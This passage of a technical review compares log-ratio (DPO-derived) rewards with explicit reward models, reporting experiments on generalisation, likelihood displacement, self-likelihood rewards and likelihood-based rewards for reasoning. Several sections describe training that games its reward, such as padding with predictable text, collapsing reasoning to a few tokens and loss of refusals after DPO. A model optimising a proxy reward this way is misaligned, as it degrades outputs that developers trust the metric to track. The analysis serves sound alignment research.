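If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and δ equals β, the new model solves it at most 2.7 times in a billion, even though its log-ratio reward ranks every pair correctly.

The theorem is less informative for wide margins. Razin and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their main experiments, where a margin of one point corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. With that factor, the model in the proof would solve almost any problem that the reference model had a realistic chance of solving. A trained model could reach the same margin on its training pairs by making the rejected answers much less likely and moving the freed probability to strings outside the data. The theorem shows that a model can rank well and generate poorly, but it takes an experiment to show whether training produces such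 a model.

For this they chose Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no method that finds one efficiently in every network. The researchers generated 1,000 ten-point networks for training and 200 for testing. In each comparison, the preferred response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was an ordering of the points that did not form one.

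Both rewards started from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, and reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs. On the test pairs, the log-ratio reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward had 0.980. The researchers also asked the model behind the log-ratio reward to produce a cycle, once per network. It failed all 1,200 times in each run, which puts its success rate well below 1%.

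Learning to rank answers therefore doesn't require learning to write them, at least on this task. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers may still help explain why language models trained with DPO often write worse answers than those trained with RLHF. That is a separate question from how well the two rewards rank answers.

### One training step

Their own explanation comes from working out how one training step on one comparison changes the reward of a response outside the data. To keep the algebra simple, they assume that training changes only the network's last layer, so the internal state h for any text stays fixed. Their experiments drop this assumption.

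Suppose people preferred response w to response l, and let z be a new response. For an explicit reward model, the step changes the reward of z by

η · g · ⟨h(z), h(w) − h(l)⟩

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the results, which gives a large number when the lists are similar. For example, let h(w) be (1, 0) and h(l) be (0, 1), and let z be a paraphrase of w with an internal state of (0.9, 0.1). The reward of w rises by 1 unit and that of z by 0.8. It makes no difference whether z and w share any words, provided that the network represents them similarly.

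A log-ratio reward behaves differently, as a one-word example shows. Suppose a user asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". The step raises the score that the last layer gives "Yes" by one unit and lowers the score of "No" by one unit. Probabilities have to sum to one, so the step also affects the other words:

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in log-ratio reward |
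|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| No | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| Certainly | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 |

"Certainly" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls by exactly as much as the reward for "Nope". If "No" had started out more likely than "Yes", the rewards for "Certainly" and "Nope" would both have risen instead. Either way, the step doesn't teach the model that "Certainly" is a better answer than "Nope".

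For longer responses, the change is a sum over pairs of positions, one in z and one in a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts, meaning the text before each position, multiplied by a coefficient:

c = (1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0) − a − b + s

Here a is the probability of the new token in the training context, and b is the probability of the training token in the new context. The term s measures how closely the model's predictions in the two contexts agree, and is the sum over the vocabulary of each token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. Pairs with the preferred response add to the reward of z, and pairs with the rejected response subtract from it.

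Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "well" 0.2, so that s is 0.38. If both responses continue with "yes", c is 0.38. If the preferred response has "yes" and the new one has "certainly", c is −0.42. c tends to be most negative when the two tokens are interchangeable, as synonyms are. Similarity between the contexts then lowers the reward of a paraphrase, whereas in an explicit reward model it raises the reward.

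Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. They keep the internal states fixed, train only on one-token responses, and assume that both kinds of reward can fit the training data perfectly. With a small enough learning rate, both reach perfect accuracy on the training data. But on pairs of tokens that never appeared in that data, the log-ratio reward stays at 50% accuracy however long training lasts. As the table shows, all log-ratio rewards start at zero, and every training step changes the rewards for "Certainly" and "Nope" by the same amount, so they remain tied.

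The explicit reward can do better, depending on the network's internal states. Of the weightings of the internal state that separate every training pair by at least one point, one has the smallest weights. After enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every new pair that this weighting ranks correctly. If the network represented "Certainly" as similar to "No", the explicit reward could fail too.

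### Paraphrased opinions

The first test of this explanation used statements from a dataset for testing whether language models agree with them. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Starting from four small language models, they trained both kinds of reward on 80 statements to score agreement above disagreement. Then they tested the rewards on paraphrased responses such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

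| Responses | Statements | Explicit reward | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Original | New | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so after training, the log-ratio reward was usually higher for the paraphrased disagreements than for the paraphrased agreements. The choice of phrases may have contributed. The paraphrased agreements begin with "My", as do two of the four original disagreements, so lowering the likelihood of those disagreements could also have lowered the reward of the paraphrased agreements. The log-ratio reward would still depend on particular tokens, but the near-total reversal may be specific to these phrases. The explicit reward was trained on the same phrases and made no mistakes.

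### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the first, Razin and colleagues trained them on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. They tested the rewards on 200 held-out pairs, on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and on mathematics and code. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table gives averages over the six models, with three training runs for each.

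| Test after training on chat | Explicit accuracy (%) | Log-ratio accuracy (%) | Explicit margin | Log-ratio margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, same source | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
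| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

Both kinds of reward fitted the training data with accuracies above 99%, so the differences come from how they generalise. The explicit reward did better on every version of the chat data. On the original and paraphrased pairs, it won all 18 comparisons between runs that started from the same model.

The accuracies support a narrower claim than Razin and colleagues' conclusion that log-ratio rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The explicit reward led by 10.6 points on the original test and 10.8 on the paraphrases, so paraphrasing lowered both rewards' accuracy by about the same amount. Translation reduced the lead to 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish, even though a translated response shares far fewer tokens with the training data. Razin and colleagues argue, in reply to the paraphrase result, that even the original test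 changes the wording, because its new responses resemble the training responses in content but use different words.

The formula for c suggests an answer to the second question. A French word is very unlikely in an English context, and an English word in a French one, so the two negative terms are close to zero. An English synonym is likely in both places, which makes the terms large. If this is right, new words degrade log-ratio rewards most when they could easily have replaced the old ones, and less when they are just unfamiliar. The experiments didn't test this directly.

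When the subject changed, the log-ratio reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. It led by 22.4 points on one mathematics test and 7.6 on code, and tied on the other mathematics test. The explicit reward is therefore not always the better of the two. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the log-ratio reward's advantage to future work.

In the second experiment they trained on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

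| Test after training on mathematics | Explicit accuracy (%) | Log-ratio accuracy (%) | Explicit margin | Log-ratio margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source | 97.1 | 97.2 | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8 | 51.5 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Chat, average of four versions | 48.1 | 46.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 60.4 | 74.0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The second row has the largest gap in either table. Razin and colleagues count it as a change of wording, because the subject is still mathematics but the solutions come from a different source. The log-ratio reward scored 73.7% on the same test after training on chat, so training on mathematics left it much worse at judging mathematics than training on chat did. This is strong evidence that it had learned something peculiar to the RewardMATH solutions. The explicit reward's 98.8% is higher than its score on held-out pairs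 from the training source, so it may partly reflect a clue that the two datasets share, such as a style of presentation, that has little to do with correctness.

### Other possible causes

A log-ratio reward also depends on the network's internal state at every position, whereas the usual explicit reward uses only the last one. The earlier states might make it less accurate, because they don't yet contain the whole answer. The log-ratio reward also uses a reference model, which the explicit reward does not. Razin and colleagues tested both differences on Llama 3.1 8B by training an explicit reward on the average of all the internal states and a likelihood reward without the reference model. The pattern stayed the same in both cases, so neither difference accounts for the gap.

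They also trained the same six models as yes-or-no judges. After training on chat, the judges were 71.4% accurate on the original test, 66.7% on paraphrases, 49.7% on the RewardBench mathematics test and 78.6% on its code test. These results are much closer to the explicit reward's than to the log-ratio reward's. A judge's reward is also a token probability, so token probabilities in themselves aren't the problem. Training a judge changes the probability of "Yes" rather than the probabilities of the words in the response.

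The main limitation is the small scale of the experiments. Developers often train reward models on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and a larger dataset would leave out fewer synonyms. The models were also small, and each test contained at most 200 pairs. Averaging over models and runs doesn't remove the chance that a particular set of pairs favored one kind of reward, so differences of two or three points mean little.

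### Benchmarks in 2026

Newer benchmarks compare released models, which gives less control but more variety. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether rewards adapt to what a user asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four responses in different styles, from terse and formal to casual and wordy, and then wrote a prompt to suit each one. For each prompt, a reward has to score the response that fits it above the other three. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts for which it did so, where guessing would get 25%.

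| Reward | Pairs correct (%) | Best of four correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (explicit) | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model (explicit) | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO (log-ratio) | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr 7B (log-ratio) | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, endogenous reward | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, yes-or-no judge | 66.8 | 43.8 |

The two Tulu models are the closest comparison because they are built on the same network. Of the two, the explicit reward scores 7.3 points higher on pairs and 8.2 points higher on the choice among four. Both log-ratio rewards are only slightly better than guessing. The endogenous reward scores higher than both of them but lower than the same Qwen model used as a yes-or-no judge, whereas on RM-Bench it scores higher than the judge.

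Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether a reward ranked the four responses identically for all three versions. The two log-ratio rewards did so for 58.8% and 55.9% of prompts, close to the best explicit reward's 60.4%. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' explanation, which concerns new wording in the responses, because this test changed only the prompts and kept the responses' exact tokens.

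Log-ratio rewards do worse still on long texts. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models rank research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. Averaged over several ranking tasks, two rewards derived from DPO models scored 36.7% and 31.1%, while the best explicit reward model scored 63.8% and the best judge 78.9%. On simple pairs, the DPO-derived rewards were right only 44.4% and 40.9% of the time. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in age, size and training data. But one of the DPO-derived rewards comes from a model based on Mistral 7B, and three explicit reward models with the same base averaged between 51.6% and 54.5%. Explicit reward models don't always do better, though, since the benchmark classes the model with the lowest average, 25.7%, as one of them.

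Some benchmarks no longer include log-ratio rewards. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) test only explicit reward models and language models acting as judges.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while training also depends on their sizes. Suppose people prefer C to B and B to A. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C have perfect accuracy, and so do rewards of 0, 0.1 and 10. In the running example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 52.9% under the first set and 99.98% under the second.

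The margin captures part of this information. In earlier work, Razin and other colleagues proved that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward varies little among a model's responses, because the updates have little basis for favoring one response over another. The explicit reward has the larger margin in every row of both tables, which should help training. But after training on chat, it had a margin of 1.09 on the RewardBench mathematics test and an accuracy of only 51.3%, so a model trained on that reward would receive a strong signal that was wrong about half the time.

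Held-out pairs also come from a fixed collection, whereas a model in training keeps producing new text. Pan and colleagues explain that as the language model changes, the reward model has to score responses that differ more and more from its training data. They add that even a slightly reworded response is probably absent from that data, which helps explain why scores can change a lot when the meaning doesn't. A good result on held-out pairs may therefore be weak evidence of how well the reward model will score responses produced later in training. Zhou and Li likewise warn that a higher score on their benchmark may not lead to a better language model.

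A model's output can get worse even when its accuracy is high. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with DPO on a standard set of human comparisons. As the model moved away from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference model rose at first and then declined.

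## Detecting when training drives reward and likelihood apart

Developers who logged only accuracy on held-out pairs would have missed the decline in the *Ultra-DPO* experiment. Reward and likelihood can diverge in at least three kinds of training. Preference training can make good responses less likely. A model that trains on its own likelihood drifts towards stock phrases. A model rewarded for making a known answer likely may stop reasoning before it answers.

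### Only the gap affects the DPO loss

Suppose annotators compare only B and C from the running example and prefer C. The table shows two models that DPO training at β = 1 could produce.

| | A | B | C | Log ratio of B | Log ratio of C | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.099 | 0.693 | 1.792 | 0.154 |
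| Model 2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −3.401 | −1.609 | 1.792 | 0.154 |

Model 1 moves probability from B to C, as the annotators would want. Model 2 cuts C's probability to a fifth and moves the lost probability to A, which the annotators never compared with anything. Both models have the same loss because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. If training then cut Model 2's probability for B to 0.0001 and left C at 0.04, its loss would drop to 0.002, far below Model 1's.

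Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that DPO does not push the lost probability back up later, because its updates shrink towards zero once the gap is wide. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the result likelihood displacement, where the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

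*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on the same 100 pairs for 1,000 passes. The average log-likelihood of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap therefore grew from 11.7 to 128.6, a large improvement as measured by the loss, even though the preferred responses became about 10²⁶ times less likely. Developers rarely make more than a few passes, but the likelihood of preferred responses typically falls in those shorter runs too.

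A fall in the preferred response's likelihood doesn't prove that training failed, because the preferred response is only the better of two. Suppose annotators compare random pairs of different responses from the reference model in the running example. B is the preferred response in about 41% of these comparisons, mostly because it beats A. But at β = 0.1 the exact optimum gives C nearly all the probability. Averaged over the comparisons, the log-likelihood of the preferred response is then 5.8 lower than under the reference model, even though training has worked perfectly. Whether training failed depends on which responses gained the probability, and we can't tell that from the likelihoods of the training pairs.

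### Why finite data push rewards towards infinity

Most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair. If an annotator chose w over l once, the data contain no case of l winning, so the best fit predicts w with certainty. The logistic function reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap. For example, the loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If ten annotators had judged the pair and seven had chosen w, the best gap would be 0.85.

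*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes DPO under the assumptions that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. It proves that the loss then approaches its minimum for any model that drives the probability of the rejected responses to zero and leaves the preferred ones with some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses outside the data. A larger β doesn't prevent this. A reward gap of 5 requires the log ratios to move 50 apart at β = 0.1 and only 5 apart at β = 1, but at either value the loss keeps falling as the gap widens further.

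Real networks share their weights across responses, so the theorem describes the direction in which training pushes a model more than where the model usually ends up. Training an explicit reward model on the same comparisons also pushes it to widen every gap. But its scores aren't log-probabilities, so an inflated score doesn't make any response less likely, and developers can stop its training early or limit its scores before a language model uses them.

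### Where the lost probability goes

Fisch and colleagues analyze a simple language model that picks each word independently of the others. Its vocabulary is "it", "is", "very", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and people prefer "it is very good" to "it is very bad". The sentences differ only in the last word, so training raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount.

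| Change in the two scores | "it is very good" | "it is very bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | below 0.000001 | 0.568 |

The preferred sentence's probability rises slightly and then collapses, because making "good" more likely at every position leaves less probability for the other three words. *ACPO* (2026) found the same rise and fall when training models that handle both images and text. A real language model uses context and wouldn't repeat one word like this, but training still pushes it towards whatever distinguishes the two responses.

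Razin and colleagues observed the probability of the preferred answer fall in real models with single-token answers. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly trained three models to give the preferred answer, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in that probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
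|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

They call displacement benign when equally good responses gain probability, as in the top row, and catastrophic when much worse ones do. Catastrophic cases occur when the two answers have similar meanings. The last layer stores a list of numbers for each token, and a token's score is high when its list matches the network's internal state. Training moves that state towards the list for "No" minus the list for "Never", which cancels out whatever the two words have in common, such as negation.

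Suppose the first number stands for negation and the second for plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 1), so each unit of training raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2, and leaves that of "Never" unchanged. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, three units bring them to 0.457, 0.003 and 0.540. "No" is now far more likely than "Never", but the model answers "Yes" more than half the time.

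The same thing happened with whole responses when Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. In those cases, a reward model chose the preferred one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it fell similarly on new requests. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

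Displacement is often less harmful than this, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most token log ratios after DPO lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in each response was typically around −10. One such token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. The total likelihood therefore exaggerates how much the model's writing has changed, and it helps to log the lowest token ratio as well. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a pattern that is harder to dismiss, in which preferred and rejected responses both become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident in.

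### Repairs for preference training

The gap has no upper limit, and nothing anchors the likelihoods on either side of it. Some remedies address only the first problem. IPO, an early alternative to DPO, aims for the same fixed gap in every pair. If C beats B and B beats A, IPO places C two units above A. Oddly, adding a comparison in which C also beats A shrinks that distance to 1.33 units. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too.

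Fisch and colleagues instead take the size of each gap from an explicit reward model. They use a distillation loss with the same squared form as REBEL's, but compute it on a fixed dataset. *Beyond RLHF* also distils a reward model, with a different loss. A reward gap of 2 is now a target that training can reach and stop at. But lowering both likelihoods by the same factor still doesn't change the loss, so Model 2 fits any single pair as well as Model 1 does. Only comparisons that link the pair to the rest of the response space would rule out Model 2.

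The "pessimistic" version adds a penalty on KL(ref ‖ p), which is large when the model gives low probability to responses that are likely under the reference model. This penalty does anchor the likelihoods. The pessimistic version can also use several reward models, with each update training the language model toward the one it already fits best.

The main experiment tested a different weakness, biased data. Fisch and colleagues relabelled pairs of forum summaries with a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth, then chose training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method with distillation achieved significantly more true reward than DPO and IPO, and distilling from five reward models with different length biases generally did best. The advantage nearly vanished on Anthropic's helpfulness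 data, to which they added no bias. There, the version with five reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. These results support using a reward model when the data are biased, but they are only indirect evidence about falling likelihoods.

Guo and colleagues trace the missing anchor to a shortcut in DPO itself. They show that the average DPO loss over all possible pairs has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. One raises or lowers each response according to how often it wins:

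−β · average of (win rate of y − ½) · log p(y)

The other part doesn't involve preferences. It penalises differences between log ratios, which holds the model near the reference model. In practice DPO computes both parts only on the labelled pairs, so a shift shared by both responses in a pair isn't penalised. The penalty needs no labels, so it could in principle cover every possible response, but there are far too many to compute it for all of them.

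Their method, PRO, groups all unlabelled responses into one artificial response, whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave over. If an optimum exists, the ratio of a response's probability to its probability under the reference model must then be higher for a response that tends to win than for the unlabelled group, and lower for one that tends to lose. Model 1 meets this condition, since the ratio is 2 for C, which tends to win, 1 for A, which is unlabelled, and 0.33 for B, which tends to lose. Model 2 doesn't, because the ratio is 0.2 for C and 1.9 for A.

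For long texts, the labelled responses have such tiny probabilities that the artificial response has nearly all the probability under both models. Preferred responses therefore can't end up noticeably less likely than they started. This guarantee may be too strong, because it also protects a poor response that was preferred only because the alternative was worse. In the experiments, PRO reduced the fall in likelihoods and matched or beat DPO. It also worked with labels on individual responses, even when undesired responses outnumbered desired ones 100 to 1.

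Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The penalty is an average of t · log t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Because t · log t is 0 at t = 1 but −0.368 at t = 0.368, lowering a response's probability can reduce the penalty. The full KL divergence also covers the responses that gain the lost probability, and their terms at least offset this reduction. Under the flawed objective, the optimum cuts every response in the data to 37% of its reference probability or less, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

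Their fix replaces t · log t with ½(log t)², which is smallest at t = 1. In effect, β then varies by response. If a preferred response becomes half as likely, its β doubles, which pulls its likelihood back up more strongly. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on forum summaries, this reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Im and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses constant:

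λ · (log [(p(w) + p(l)) / (ref(w) + ref(l))])²

where λ sets its strength and each probability is the geometric mean over tokens. For Model 1 the penalty is zero, because B and C still share half the probability. For Model 2 it is 5.3λ. The table compares the method, N-DPO, with two older repairs, both of which push up the likelihood of the preferred response. One adds ordinary imitation of that response to the loss, and the other is called DPOP. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

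| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.8 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 21.7 | 23.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with imitation | 4.1 | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| DPOP | 15.9 | 18.2 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.0 | 25.5 | 9.9 |

DPO also lowered the models' average on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 1.6 to 3.3 points. N-DPO raised it for two of the models and lowered it by one point for Mistral. The very low scores for DPO with imitation may be partly due to poor settings, since the Llama model trained that way ranked only 37.7% of held-out pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

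Changing the data may work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal states over all positions of each response, giving S(w) and S(l), and compute

⟨S(w), S(l)⟩ − ⟨S(w), S(w)⟩

The score is high when the network represents the two responses similarly. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, preferred responses lost more likelihood in higher-scoring groups and became more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two texts didn't predict this. In the refusal experiment, training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Discarding 95% of a dataset wastes a lot of data, but refusals fell again when more than about 15% was kept. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference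 Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for such methods.

### When a model trains on its own likelihood

The endogenous reward uses a model's own log-likelihood as its reward, without any comparisons. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, give a short proof of where this leads. Fix the text so far, and let p(v) be the original model's probability for the next token v. A new model q earns, on average,

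Σ q(v) · log p(v)

This weighted average can't exceed the largest log p(v), so the best q puts all its weight on the most likely token, and perfect training would always produce the most predictable continuation. Maximising any other reward without a penalty likewise puts all the weight on the highest-reward option.

Averaging the reward over the length of a response, as Wang and colleagues do, removes the penalty for long answers but rewards padding with predictable text. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an average reward of −0.69. Adding fifty stock tokens with a probability of 0.95 each raises the average to −0.37. Wang and colleagues call the resulting drift towards common, formulaic text "triviality bias".

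Their correction requires two models: a specialist, s, fine-tuned on good writing, and the same model before fine-tuning, b. The reward for a token is

log s(v) + k · (1 − s(v))^λ · log [s(v)/b(v)]

where k and λ are positive settings. The added term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and the factor in front of it switches the bonus off for tokens that are nearly certain anyway. With k = λ = 1:

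| Token | Before fine-tuning | Specialist | Plain reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock word | 0.94 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Word typical of good writing | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.05 |
| Equally rare word, unchanged | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

To test it, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of 20,000 writing samples and used the other half as prompts for reinforcement learning. AI judges scored the writing. The mathematics column shows the average score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, on six tests after it was fine-tuned on worked solutions.

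| Training | LongBench-Write | Literature and arts | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 54.0 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.1 | 63.1 | 44.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then plain reward | 84.5 | 64.6 | 48.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then corrected reward | 86.3 | 67.8 | 50.2 |

The plain reward still improved on fine-tuning in eight of the nine writing scores, and the corrected reward beat the plain reward in all nine, once by only 0.1. The proof doesn't contradict this, because it describes the end of unlimited training. The experiment stopped far short of that, used a KL penalty, and included a human or curated answer in each group of attempts for comparison. Moderate sharpening can remove a model's clumsier choices before it removes the interesting ones.

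A separate analysis suggests that the corrected reward identifies good sentences better than the plain reward does. Three AI judges picked the best sentences in 10,000 texts. These sentences averaged −1.11 under the plain reward, slightly below the −1.08 average for the rest. Under the corrected reward, they averaged −0.80, above the rest at −0.93. When the researchers ranked the sentences in each text by reward, the top-ranked sentences included 20.7% of the judges' choices under the plain reward and 35.8% under the corrected one.

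However, when the correction was used without the plain log-likelihood, the LongBench-Write score fell to 76.2, well below that of fine-tuning. In *Beyond Imitation*, by contrast, a log ratio between two checkpoints was the best reward, so the right mixture probably depends on how far apart the two models are. Wang and colleagues also found that entropy fell more gradually with the corrected reward, which makes entropy the natural warning signal here. The plain reward can't be used as a warning signal because it keeps rising as the text becomes more predictable.

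### Rewarding reasoning with a known answer

When the correct answer is known, likelihood can instead be used to reward the reasoning that leads to it. The model writes its reasoning, z, and the reward depends on how likely the known answer, a, is to follow. The reward doesn't depend on how likely the reasoning itself is, so an unusual argument can score well if it makes the correct answer likely. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this reward. The table shows what each version gives to a better and a worse piece of reasoning.

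| Reward | One-token answer, probability 0.6 or 0.3 | 100-token answer, 0.8 or 0.7 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 or 0.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Log-probability | −0.51 or −1.20 | −22.3 or −35.7 |
| Log-probability divided by length | −0.51 or −1.20 | −0.22 or −0.36 |
| Average token probability | 0.6 or 0.3 | 0.8 or 0.7 |

The plain probability equals the average reward from sampling an answer and scoring it 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It is a less noisy version of that reward when answers are short, but for long answers it is practically zero whatever the reasoning, so the model learns nothing. Dividing the log-probability by answer length stops questions with long answers from dominating training, without changing which reasoning scores higher for a given question.

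Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers and two open-ended sets, one of written proofs and one of general instructions. The table gives the results for Llama on MATH and the proofs. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the known answers, so lower is better. It is e raised to minus the average log-probability per token.

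| Training | MATH, likeliest answer correct (%) | MATH, sampled answer correct (%) | MATH perplexity | Proof perplexity | Tokens of reasoning before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 3.62 | 474 |
| Answer checker | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | – | – |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 9 |
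| Log-probability divided by length | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.3 | 3.06 | 9 |
| Imitating answers, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 3.04 | 5 |

On checkable problems, all the likelihood rewards did about as well as the checker when the model gave its most likely answer. The log-probability reward did clearly worse when the model sampled its answers. Cutting the right answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the log-probability reward by 4.6 but the probability reward by only 0.0099. Training on log-probability therefore leads a model to keep some probability on every plausible answer, which improves perplexity but means that sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

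On the proofs, rewarding plain probability taught the model nothing, as expected. The other rewards matched imitation, but they cut the reasoning to nine tokens, including formatting, which is almost none. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the known answer, so training first favored short reasoning. The length later recovered on checkable problems but never on open-ended ones. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, and they note that earlier work with about ten times as much training eventually beat imitation.

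The only measure of success on the open-ended tasks was the likelihood of the known answers, which is nearly the same quantity as the reward. A model could write an excellent proof that differs from the known one and still score badly. For these tasks, developers should log the length of the reasoning and have someone judge new answers from the model.

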